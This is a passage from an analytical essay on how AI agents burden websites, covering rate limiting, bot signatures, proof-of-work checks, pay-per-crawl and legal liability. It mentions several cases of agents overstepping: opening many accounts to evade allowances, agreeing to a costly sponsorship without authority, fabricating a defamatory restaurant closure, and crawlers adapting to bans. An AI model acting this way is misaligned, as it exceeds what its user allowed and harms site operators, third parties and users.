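Economists call a cost an externality if it falls on someone who neither chose the activity nor receives payment for it. The $1,600 for extra drafts isn't an externality if the generator's operator charges for each picture, because the operator offered the service at that price. It also isn't one under a free tier if the agents stay within the published allowance, because the operator chose to give those pictures away, probably to attract customers. It becomes an externality if an agent opens a hundred accounts to get a hundred allowances, because the operator never agreed to that.

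An open news site is a harder case. It lets the public in and hopes to earn money from adverts and subscriptions, but it has always served some visitors who bring in no money, such as people who block adverts. An agent that reads one article is hardly different from them. The site can more reasonably say that agents impose a cost if it has told them to stay away, or if they request far more pages than any reader would.

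Wikimedia charges readers nothing and relies on donations, so it can't treat the traffic as a cost of serving customers. Mueller and colleagues state its position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Wikimedia has made paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue that these deals can be read narrowly as cost recovery, but that AI companies are also turning volunteers' labour into proprietary models worth billions. Paying for the servers doesn't compensate the volunteers, though many of them chose to write under a licence that lets companies reuse their work.

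Third parties often have a clearer complaint than the agent's user or the site. Researchers whose Wikidata queries timed out in May had not agreed to share the service with many agents, and nobody compensated them. The volunteers who spend evenings reviewing unwanted code are in a similar position.

The person who causes an externality has no financial reason to reduce it, so the concept is useful for deciding where a rule or a price is needed. But an externality isn't necessarily unlawful. A larger hosting bill, for example, may not be enough for a trespass to chattels claim.

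### Lost visits and distorted advertising figures

A site can also lose money when people stop visiting. Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from a year earlier. It noticed the decline only after an odd surge of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, led it to improve its bot detection (FlowingData, 2025). Wikimedia blames both generative AI and social media, so the 8% doesn't measure AI's effect alone. A University of Washington paper isolated the effect of Google's AI Overviews and found that they reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes that measure (Southern, 2026). Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories, but they don't show that crawling caused the declines.

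These figures mostly cover AI answers in general, and agents could have a different effect. Someone who has an agent summarise an article may never open it, but someone who has an agent fill in a form may not have wanted to browse the site anyway.

A business that loses customers to a better service has not usually been wronged. A new bakery can take half of an old one's trade without owing it anything. Newspapers argue that summaries of their articles are different because they draw readers away using the newspapers' own reporting. Under copyright law, that argument succeeds only when the summary follows the article too closely.

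Agents that do load the whole page can distort advertising figures. The marketing firm Seer Interactive, which Osmonbekov quotes, warns that they can "inflate engagement" and make visits look longer or shorter than they are. If nobody detects the agent, an advertiser charged per view pays for an advert no person saw. If the advertising system detects it, the advertiser pays nothing and the site has served the page for free. Better detection therefore moves the loss from the advertiser to the site.

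### Do agents pay their way?

Agent providers can answer that their products bring customers. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) offers some support for this. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, requests from ChatGPT-User fell by 6% while visits from people who clicked a link in ChatGPT rose by 17%. Meta's two AI bots, which collect training data and build a search index, made 9.1 billion requests in the second quarter and sent back almost no visitors. On these figures, the fetches most closely connected with users' questions also come with the most visitors.

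TollBit's data are less encouraging. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports one human visit from an AI app for every 179 AI bot visits to European publishers in the first half of 2026. The ratio worsened from 150 bot visits per human visit in the first quarter to 227 in the second. But TollBit counts many kinds of AI bot, so its data can't show how many human visits user-triggered fetches bring. Shops may do better. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) cites an Adobe figure that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose by 393% in a year. That figure counts people following links, not purchases by agents, and a large percentage increase can start from a very small number.

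Providers can also argue that an agent's requests replace a person's. If an agent opens the same four hotel pages that a person would have opened, the site's load hardly changes. But PPC Land contrasts a person who opens three or four pages to research a camera with an agent that can issue thousands of requests for the same task, because each fetch costs so little and more sources improve the answer. Agents also make it easy to run searches that nobody would have done by hand, and all of those requests add to the site's load.

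For a shop, the extra requests may be worth serving. If a page costs a hundredth of a cent to serve and an agent opens 200 of them, the visit costs 2 cents. A shop that makes $5 on each sale breaks even if one such visit in 250 ends in a purchase. It may still object, as Amazon does, perhaps because it also sells advertising that an agent's user never sees. A newspaper whose article is summarized on somebody's blog has no sale to offset the cost, and Wikimedia is unlikely to receive a donation from an agent.

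## How can a service limit, identify or charge agents?

A site that loses money on agents can act without waiting for a court. It can cap how much each client uses, ask agents to identify themselves, require visitors' computers to complete a computation before getting access, or charge for requests. Each measure can cut the site's costs but can also turn away people it wants to serve.

### The token bucket

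A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. The service gives each client an imaginary bucket of tokens and takes some out for every request. Suppose a bucket holds 100 tokens and gains one a second until it is full. A page costs 1 token and a generated picture costs 50. When a request arrives, the server takes three steps:

1. It adds one token for each second since it last updated the bucket, up to the maximum of 100.
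2. It looks up what the request costs.
3. If the bucket holds enough tokens, it subtracts the cost and does the work. If not, it refuses the request and leaves the tokens alone.

A client with a full bucket can request two pictures at once, which empties it. It can request a third 50 seconds later, and then one every 50 seconds. If it opens only pages, it can open 100 in a burst and then one a second. The bucket's size limits the largest burst, and the refill rate limits the long-run average. In one hour, this client can request at most 74 pictures or open 3,700 pages.

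A plain limit on the number of requests would count a picture and a page equally. Deducting more tokens for a picture is therefore useful, but the amounts have to roughly match the operator's costs. If a picture costs the operator 400 times as much as a page, and a page uses one token, then 50 tokens for a picture is far too few. Deducting 400 would require a larger bucket, because one that holds 100 tokens could never hold enough for a picture.

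The bucket limits how often jobs start, but not how many run at once. If each picture took five minutes, the client could have seven in progress at the same time, so an image generator may need a separate cap on simultaneous jobs. Other services limit the amount of data downloaded. Duke Libraries, for example, temporarily blocks an account that downloads more than 500 megabytes of licensed material in 30 minutes.

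### Whose bucket is it?

Services have long treated each network address as one user, but *Clear Human Web* (2026) argues that this no longer works. Agents make this problem worse because some send many users' requests from the same provider's servers, while others share an address with their user.

| One bucket for each | If many users share the provider's servers | If the agent runs on the user's machine |
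|---|---|---|
| Network address | A few busy users can block everyone else on that address | A busy agent can block its own user, and others on the same office or mobile network |
| Account | Users stay separate if each has an account; visitors without one are shut out or need another limit | The agent can use up its own user's allowance |
| API key | If the key is the provider's, one runaway job can block all the provider's users | If the key is the user's, the agent can block the user's other programs |
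| Agent provider | Light users lose access once the provider's total is too high | The same, if the agent identifies itself; otherwise the limit misses it |

Suppose 10,000 users of a hosted agent each open one page on the news site within the same minute, and the provider spreads the requests evenly across 20 addresses, or 500 per address. The bucket above allows each address at most 160 requests in a minute, so the site turns away about two-thirds of the users, although each asked for only one page.

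A service could set a separate limit for each user of an AI agent provider, but it can't tell those users apart unless the provider helps, for example by attaching a random label for each user to its requests. The service could then stop one runaway job without cutting off everyone else. It would probably still cap the provider's total, since a dishonest provider could invent labels to get a larger allowance.

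Limits per address also fail against a crawler that uses many addresses. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes such traffic at the University of North Carolina's libraries. On 4 December 2024, the library catalogue received 648,861 requests from 22,861 addresses, not counting requests from addresses the library had already blocked. That averages about 28 requests per address, and a daily limit low enough to stop them would also stop a student doing an ordinary search.

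The library had more success when it blocked crawlers based on their searches. Many of these searches combined an unusual number of filters, which made them slow to answer. The library began banning addresses that exceeded a threshold of between 8 and 12 filters, and requests fell by 81%, from 3.6 million in the week before to 673,000 in the week after. The bans worked for nearly a month before the crawlers adapted.

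After several other measures failed or proved too expensive, the library put Cloudflare's Turnstile, a mostly automatic browser check, in front of searches with filters. Server load returned to normal within hours. The library knew of only two cases in the first four months of the check causing trouble for legitimate users. It had exempted people on the campus network and checked other browsers only once a day. The Science History Institute's *Cloudflare Turnstile bot detection* describes a similar setup, in which visitors may face a check after about ten searches. Both institutions focused on pages that take a lot of server work, so an agent can still open an ordinary record for its user.

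### When the answer is "wait"

A server that refuses a request because of a rate limit normally replies with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header, which gives either the number of seconds to wait or the date and time after which to retry. A client that emptied its bucket on two pictures and immediately asked for a third could get a 429 with "Retry-After: 50".

A well-behaved agent then does the following:

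- It pauses everything that uses the same allowance, including jobs it is running in parallel.
- It waits at least as long as the header asks, plus a short random delay.
- If there is no header, it waits longer after each refusal, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8, again with some randomness.
- After a few attempts it gives up and tells the user. It doesn't look for another account or address to use.

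Before it repeats an order, the agent also needs to know whether the first attempt failed. A 429 normally means the server didn't do the work. But if the connection timed out, the generator may have finished the picture and charged for it. Many paid APIs let a client put a unique label on each order so that the server can recognise a repeat.

Clients that retry without waiting longer each time can turn a short surge into a long overload. For example, a server that can answer 100 requests a second might receive 120 new ones a second for ten seconds. If every refused client tries again one second later, the server faces 140 requests in the next second, then 160, and 300 by the tenth second. If new requests then fall to 90 a second, the server can answer only 10 of the 200 retrying clients each second, so it stays overloaded for about another 20 seconds. The overload could last longer in practice,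 because refusing requests also uses some of the server's capacity. Casden and colleagues saw a similar cycle, in which slow responses led to long queues and repeated queries.

Increasing the delay after each failed attempt spreads retries out, and adding a random amount to each delay stops clients from returning together. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026) warns that if a daily quota resets at 18:00, all the waiting clients will probably return then. Delays don't help if new requests permanently exceed the server's capacity, so agents also have to stop retrying at some point.

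### A standard way to announce limits

An agent could avoid many refusals if it knew the limit in advance. Many services already announce their limits in headers, but they use different names, or the same names with different meanings. Polli and colleagues propose two standard headers in a draft for the IETF, a standards body. RateLimit-Policy gives the rule, such as 100 requests per 60 seconds, and RateLimit gives how many requests are left, such as 50 for the next 30 seconds.

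The numbers are hints, and the server may still refuse a client that stays within them. If the response also has a Retry-After header, the client must follow it. A server can set separate quotas for each user or application, which would help the provider with 10,000 users. Under the draft, servers can count requests, bytes or simultaneous requests. The draft has no built-in unit for counting one picture as 50 pages, though services could register new units.

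The proposal is not yet a standard. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue thought the technical design seemed sound but marked version 10 "Not Ready" because of many smaller problems. Version 11 followed on 23 May 2026. Its expiry date of 24 November is routine, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. Agents can already obey 429 responses and the Retry-After header, which are established parts of HTTP.

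### Signed requests

A site must recognise an agent provider's agents to give that provider its own limit. The user-agent string is the simplest clue, and some services require an honest one. In terms announced by DeVault (2025), the code host SourceHut asks automated software to name itself and its operator, give contact details, and keep to a rate that doesn't slow the service for others. But anyone can copy another agent's string. An agent that uses Chromium may also have a harmless reason to send Chromium's usual string, since some pages won't display properly without it.

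Web Bot Auth replaces the string with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

1. The agent provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the site's name and an expiry time, and the request says where to find the public key.
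3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and keeps the key for later requests.

The site can then give that web address its own bucket, or block it. A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at that address, not whether the agent is harmless, whether the site has authorised it, or which user sent it. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse the signature until it expires, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

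Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, so the idea has powerful supporters. Cloudflare checks these signatures for its customers, and Amazon offers signing in the hosted browser it sells to agent developers. But hardly any prominent agents signed their requests at the end of 2025. The IETF group planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, but the protocol was still a draft in September.

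Signatures don't reduce load by themselves, and agent providers have mixed reasons to adopt them, because signing makes an agent easier for a site to admit but also easier to refuse. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests that some sites will refuse. A provider whose agents run in users' own browsers may therefore prefer them to look like any other visitor. Meunier and Major stress that a site can't infer anything from a missing signature, since most human visitors don't sign their requests either.

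For a small developer, publishing a key is much cheaper than buying a block of network addresses with a good reputation. The larger danger is that sites will accept signatures only from companies they know. Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let any agent publish its identity, purpose and expected request rate. This might help newcomers, but a site would still have to decide whether to believe that information.

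Privacy depends on whom the key represents. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, because sites could use it to track them. A single key for the whole provider avoids this, but thousands of users then share one limit again. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let sites enforce rate limits without tying a request to a particular sender. *Clear Human Web* instead proposes a part of the web where a real person vouches for every client. That would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands, but it would also exclude people who can't or won't get the required proof of identity.

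### Anubis and proof of work

A site can also slow clients down without knowing who they are. In a proof-of-work check, the visitor's computer has to solve a puzzle before it gets the page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that solving the puzzle takes much more computation than checking the answer. In a typical version, described in *NGCaptcha* (2025), the server sends a random value and the browser combines it with one number after another. It runs each combination through a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 until a result starts with enough zeros. The server can then check the answer with a single calculation.

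Anubis, which is free, is the best-known program that makes a browser solve a puzzle before it can open a page. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, a post by its author, explains that the browser keeps a signed token after solving the puzzle and sends it with later requests, so it doesn't have to solve one for every page. An agent in the user's own browser can use the same token, but a hosted agent that starts a fresh browser for each job has to solve a puzzle each time.

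Libraries, scholarly publishers and open-source projects have adopted Anubis. *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a forum discussion, covers its use at OAPEN, a library of open-access books. There, a representative of the Finnish platforms Journal.fi and Edition.fi reports that traffic fell by 60% to 70% with no reports of blocked visitors. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than the fall in traffic, because readers who can't get in may leave without reporting it. The platforms' visitor numbers also can no longer be compared with those of journals that don't use Anubis, which matters when funders ask for them.

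The Linux archives git.kernel.org and lore.kernel.org also use Anubis, as an administrator announced under the name monsieuricon. The puzzles seem to add little to a scraper's costs. If each takes two seconds and a rented processor core costs 4 cents an hour, 100,000 puzzles cost about $2.20. Much of Anubis's effect therefore probably comes from scrapers that never attempt the puzzle. One reply to the announcement argued instead that the puzzle is a small burden for a person but a substantial cost for a scraper that makes hundreds of thousands of requests.

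Raising the difficulty doesn't help much, because each extra level in Anubis multiplies the average work by 16. Level 5 takes about a million guesses and level 6 about 17 million. Ryabitsev-Prime, the administrator of the Linux archives, found evidence that bots were solving level 5, and wrote that level 6 makes a site usable only for "extremely patient people". One person in that discussion said an ordinary laptop had once taken more than three minutes to get in. The wait is longest for people with old or cheap devices, and some privacy-conscious readers turn off the browser features that these puzzles need. The post *I hate compilers* describes plans for new Anubis puzzles with a slower fallback, so that these readers aren't locked out.

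*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that proof of work, unlike a login, needs no personal data, but that sophisticated bots can pass it. The paper recommends using it alongside stronger checks. Those have limits too. *Clear Human Web* considers challenges of this general kind "broadly ineffective" against the solving services and agents it covers. A site can therefore expect these checks to remove careless traffic and to delay determined operators, who can keep adapting.

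Smaller operators are less able to adapt. On its *Anubis* page, Techaro calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it blocks smaller scrapers and may hinder useful bots such as the Internet Archive's. Sites can make exceptions, but only for bots they know about. Commercial filters can also disrupt legitimate uses. Mulvany describes how a hosting provider's use of Cloudflare's bot blocking stopped some internal APIs from working and broke logins that relied on customers' network addresses.

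### Charging for a request

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which lets sites charge crawlers using HTTP status 402, "Payment Required". HTTP has reserved that status since the 1990s without defining its use. A site owner decides whether each crawler may enter free, must pay or is blocked. A crawler that must pay gets a 402 response with a price. It can repeat the request with a header that accepts the price, or state in its first request the most it will pay. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. The system relies on signed requests, because otherwise one crawler's requests could be billed to another's operator.

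If the news site charged 1 cent for a page that costs a hundredth of a cent to serve, the payment would be 100 times the serving cost. For a hosted agent on a $20 monthly subscription, 2,000 such pages would use up the whole fee. The agent's provider would have good reason to fetch fewer pages, but also to choose free sources over better ones that charge. Paying for a page doesn't necessarily give the provider or user a licence to adapt the article.

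Cloudflare designed the system for crawlers, but a site may want to treat agents differently. Cloudflare classifies training crawlers separately from AI assistants, so a newspaper could charge a company that collects training data but admit an agent whose user has asked about one article.

**x402** is an open payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The server answers an agent's request with a 402 response that gives the price and where to send the payment. The agent's digital wallet signs a payment, usually in a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server, or a payment company working for it, checks and settles the payment before releasing the content.

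Payment from a crypto wallet suits a generator that sells pictures for 4 cents each, because the agent needs neither an account nor a monthly plan, and a small agent provider can buy on the same terms as a large one. But the generator may know only the wallet's address, which makes it harder to trace the buyer if the picture turns out to be unlawful. If the blockchain is public, anyone who links the wallet to a person can also see the wallet's history. And because these payments are hard to reverse, an agent stuck in a loop with a full wallet could lose more money than one with a credit card, unless the user has set a spending cap.

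**Really Simple Licensing** (RSL) deals with terms more than payments. A site links from robots.txt to a machine-readable file that states what AI companies may do with its content and what they owe. The terms can be free use with credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. A non-profit collective offers to negotiate for many publishers, much as royalty societies do for songwriters. An agent could read the RSL terms to find out whether the newspaper allows summaries, which it can't learn from a price per page. But like robots.txt, RSL doesn't block anyone, so a site needs another tool to stop an operator that ignores it.

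All three have attracted sellers, but there is much less evidence of revenue. Cloudflare said in August 2025 that its customers were sending more than a billion 402 responses a day, but that figure counts requests for payment, including those nobody paid. A jump in x402 payments that October came largely from people buying a speculative token. More than 1,500 organisations backed the first full version of RSL in December 2025, yet no major AI company had publicly agreed to pay under it when it launched. A 402 response saves a site the cost of serving the page, but an ordinary refusal would save the same amount.

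Charging could also strengthen companies that are already large. Big AI companies can negotiate discounts or buy access to whole archives, while a small agent provider must pay the listed price or go without access. Newspapers that depend on Google's search traffic can't easily charge it, so its competitors would be the main ones paying. Cloudflare could end up checking agents' identities, blocking those that fail and collecting payment from the rest. Many small institutions already depend on it. *Cloudflare Protection for Sierra ILS* reports that by mid-2025 the library software host ByWater Solutions had put 95% of the libraries using one of its two systems behind Cloudflare, and 60% of those using the other.

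## How should responsibility be divided?

So far, legal responsibility depends on the type of claim. A court may treat the user as the person who accessed Amazon, while a chatbot's operator is liable for copied lyrics and nobody compensates Wikimedia for the hours its staff lost. According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* (2026), no country has enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents. In the United States, the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes harm. The main proposals would hold the user, the agent provider, or the service that generated the content responsible, or would divide responsibility according to control.

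### The user answers, as with any tool

An agent's user should answer for how they use it, just as someone who rents a van answers for how they drive it. The user chose to use the agent, benefits from it, and is often the only person who knows what the result is for. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) adds that people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A business that would be responsible for an employee's libel shouldn't avoid responsibility by giving the same job to software.

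In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) accept that users should normally be responsible for chatbot output they can review and edit, but they think this no longer holds when software chooses its own steps. The user may then become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. Mukherjee and Chang's example is a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash while Autopilot was on.

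Supporters of user responsibility can reply that users decide how much to delegate. This is persuasive for MJ Rathbun's operator, who deliberately left the agent alone for days, but less so for a blogger who kept the provider's default settings.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a buyer for a shop. The person they act for is the principal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes three ways an agent's act can bind the principal:

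- **Actual authority** comes from what the principal told the agent, or implied by repeatedly letting it do the same kind of task.
- **Apparent authority** comes from what the principal led an outsider to believe.
- **Ratification** happens when the principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from Davos that shows how actual and apparent authority could apply to AI agents. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A request for meetings hardly gives an agent actual authority to buy a sponsorship. The organisers could have argued that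 Heyneman created apparent authority by letting software negotiate for him, but they would have needed to rely on something he did, not just on the agent's assurances.

These rules help decide whether a deal binds the user, but the software can't be a legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, notes that software can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence. A legal agent also owes its principal undivided loyalty, but an AI agent follows rules from the model's trainer, its host, the developer and the user. The developer's instructions override the user's for safety reasons. An agent loyal only to its user would be an "AI henchman" that carried out even illegal orders.

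The company behind the software can be a legal agent. In the paper's example, a fictional literary agency that uses AI to pitch manuscripts to publishers is the author's agent and is fully responsible for what its software does. Similarly, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let discrimination claims proceed past a motion to dismiss on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, was an agent of the employers using it.

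However, the paper finds no agency relationship when someone uses the coding tool Cursor to update their blog, because Cursor acts under the user's name and not its own. The restaurant post looks like a similar case, so agency law may be little help in deciding who pays for a mistake in it.

### The agent provider answers

Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The argument for treating agent providers similarly is that they instruct the software, profit from its work and can fix a fault for every user at once.

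Under the employment rule, courts must decide when an agent has left the scope of its job. They distinguish a detour, which is a small deviation, from a frolic, where the employee goes off on business of their own and the employer stops being liable. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that software has no business of its own, so every deviation should count as part of the job and the provider should be liable for all of them. Yao instead treats the user as the employer and says an agent that abandons the user's goal is on a frolic, which frees the user and leaves the developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Both papers hold the company liable, though they apply the doctrine in opposite ways. Yao's argument needs an extra step to reach the developer, because a frolic ordinarily leaves the employee liable, and here the employee is software.

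The other model is a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at a Senate hearing in September to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The European Union has moved toward this model. Mukherjee and Chang note that its revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

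The directive would do little for the people in the restaurant example. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. If the agent deleted the blogger's family photographs, the blogger might have a claim. The freelancer whose article the agent copied, the restaurant that lost bookings and the news site with a larger hosting bill would have to rely on other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave out agents like MJ Rathbun.

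A more general objection is that strict liability would make providers pay for users' deliberate misuse and might drive small developers out of business. Mukherjee and Chang would reduce liability for companies that can show good testing, monitoring and oversight. But a provider can spread the cost of claims. Claims of $2 million a year come to $2 for each of a million subscribers, while a single user who had to pay $20,000 could be ruined. This is a good argument for having the provider pay for accidents, but not for excusing a user who set out to cause harm.

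### The generating service answers

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts phone companies, which carry other people's words, with newspapers, which choose their words and are liable for them. The German ruling on Google's AI Overviews placed Google with the newspapers. Like AI Overviews, a generator composes its own text, and its operator can improve the model or its filters for every customer.

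The comparison with Google is weaker when an agent requests the text, because Google both wrote the overviews and showed them to the public. In the restaurant example, the generator returns text to whoever requested it, and its operator may not know whether anyone will publish it. If the agent requests an obviously fictional story about a filthy kitchen and then posts it as news, the generator's operator has done little wrong.

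It can still be reasonable to hold the generator's operator responsible for mistakes the generator adds. If the agent sent an article about a warning and asked for an accurate summary, the generator introduced the false report of a closure. This proposal gives no reason to hold the news site or the blog host responsible, since neither generated anything.

### Sharing responsibility according to control

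Dividing responsibility avoids making one party pay for everyone's choices, but courts need a method. Yao would examine the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
3. Was the harmful step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects an outsider or can't be undone, without asking for confirmation?

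For the restaurant post, the answer to all four questions is probably yes. The user wanted a summary online, and the agent chose a bad way to produce one. Yao would place much of the responsibility on the provider for letting a factual claim about a real business go out unchecked. A user who knowingly switched off approvals would bear a larger share, but Yao doesn't think permission to post without approval should count as permission to post fabricated, defamatory claims.

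Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client specifies the result, the contractor picks the methods, and the client usually isn't liable for those methods. But the legal test is whether the client has the right to control the work, even if the client never exercises that right. A user can usually interrupt an agent and dictate every step, so a court might decide that the user is more like an employer.

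Many legal rules depend on intention, which software lacks, so a company might escape liability by having software do the work. Ayres and Balkin would therefore presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and would hold the people behind those programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. Designers would have to test for defamatory output, filter it and fix new problems, and users would have to take reasonable steps to check a text before publishing it.

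For copyright, Ayres and Balkin propose a safe harbour under which an AI company could claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as filtering prompts and outputs and responding to owners' requests. A court would judge the company's precautions as a whole, without examining each output. The drawback is that the freelancer might recover nothing from a careful company whose system closely copied the article.

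Their approach would also weaken the actual malice rule, which protects speech about public figures. Ayres and Balkin reply that this rule exists so that people won't be afraid to speak, and software can't be afraid. They are right about software, but a provider that fears a lawsuit over every careless error about a politician may stop its agents from writing about politicians at all.

Mukherjee and Chang doubt that courts can always work out who controlled what. They describe agents as having "fluid agency", meaning that agents behave partly at random, change as the user interacts with them and adapt to new contexts. This reduces both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee harm, and it may be impossible to separate the human's contribution from the machine's. Where reasonable records can't separate them, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the two contributions as equivalent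 and stop searching for the origin. They would assign responsibility to whoever was best placed to manage the risk beforehand, and they suggest that no-fault compensation schemes could cover common, smaller harms.

This seems a sensible fallback when a person and an agent have spent a month revising each other's drafts. The restaurant post is an easier case because the article mentions a warning, the post mentions a closure, and a copy of each message in between would show where the error appeared. Courts could therefore try to divide responsibility by control first.

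### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, who may not be the one most at fault. The cheapest cost avoider differs for infringement, wasted computing and harmful posts.

**Infringement.** If agents write a million summaries and 100 of them copy too closely, causing $500 of harm each, the total harm is $50,000. Automatically comparing every summary with its original, at a tenth of a cent each, would cost $1,000. Having users spend a minute checking each one would cost about $333,000 if their time is worth $20 an hour. So the software should do the checking. The agent provider is usually better placed to do this than the generator's operator, because the provider knows that the text came from a news site and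 not from the user's own files. For a picture that contains a famous cartoon character, the generator's operator can probably prevent infringement at a lower cost, since one filter can protect all its customers.

An agent provider can limit wasted computing by writing one rule that stops every user's agent after repeated failures. But only the user knows whether an order for 25,000 pictures is a mistake, so a default spending cap that the user can raise would work better than a fixed limit. At present, the user usually pays for a runaway job on their own API key, even though the agent provider could have prevented it more easily. The provider can also often reduce traffic to an open website by reusing pages it has already fetched. Sometimes the website can reduce that traffic more easily, for example if it could offer a bulk download in place of millions of separate requests.

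Before a harmful post is published, the agent provider can easily check whether a summary contradicts its source, and a user who wants to spread a lie can prevent the harm simply by not asking for the post. After publication, the blog host can remove the post in minutes once the owner sends proof that it is false. In the United States, section 230 usually shields the host from liability, so the party that can most easily limit the harm at that stage has little legal reason to act.

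Calabresi's test is hard to apply because courts rarely have good figures for the cost of each precaution, and those costs change as models improve. The test can also assign responsibility to the victim. It may be cheaper for a newspaper to install a bot check than for every agent provider to respect its wishes, but that doesn't make it fair to hold the newspaper responsible for being open to readers. The test works best for choosing between parties who all helped cause the harm.

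### The proposals applied to the restaurant example

In each of the three cases below, the summary follows the freelancer's article too closely. In the first, the instruction is precise and the news site allows agents. Each of the other two changes one of those facts.

| Proposal | "Summarise this article" | "Post something good about local restaurants" | "Summarise this article", but the site had refused agents |
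|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers | The user pays for wording they didn't choose | The user pays for copying an article they didn't choose either | The user pays for the copying and the entry, perhaps without knowing of the refusal |
| The agent provider answers | The provider pays, even if the generator made the error | The provider pays, with a stronger case against it because its software chose the article | The provider pays for both |
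| The generating service answers | The generator's operator pays | The generator's operator pays, although the agent chose the article | The generator's operator pays for the copying; nobody pays for the entry |
| Control decides the shares | The provider and the generator's operator share, depending on the prompt | The provider's share grows | The provider also answers for the entry, or shares it with a user who knew of the refusal |
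| Objective standards of care | Whoever omitted a reasonable check pays | The provider must also take care over which sources its agent uses | Ignoring a known refusal is probably unreasonable |
| Least-cost avoider | Usually the provider, which can compare the texts | The provider, which can also choose freely licensed sources | The provider, whose software can recognise the refusal and stop |

Holding the user responsible is least convincing when the instruction is vague, and holding the generator's operator responsible leaves a gap when the complaint is about access. The other proposals mostly place responsibility on the agent provider, largely because this user did nothing unusual. Under these proposals, a user who ordered a verbatim copy would face much harsher treatment.

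### Statutes and bills

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Yao notes, the law doesn't set out how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Either can still argue that the other was at fault.

Several federal bills would go further. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that "deployers" could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* includes people who use a system for personal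 purposes in its definition of a deployer, which would cover our blogger. But an ordinary request for a summary is hardly misuse, so the claim would normally be against the developer.

Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that in 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Before its introduction, Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That would divide fault according to what each party controls, but only for hacking. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act to help third parties sue AI developers. A broader discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to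 Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

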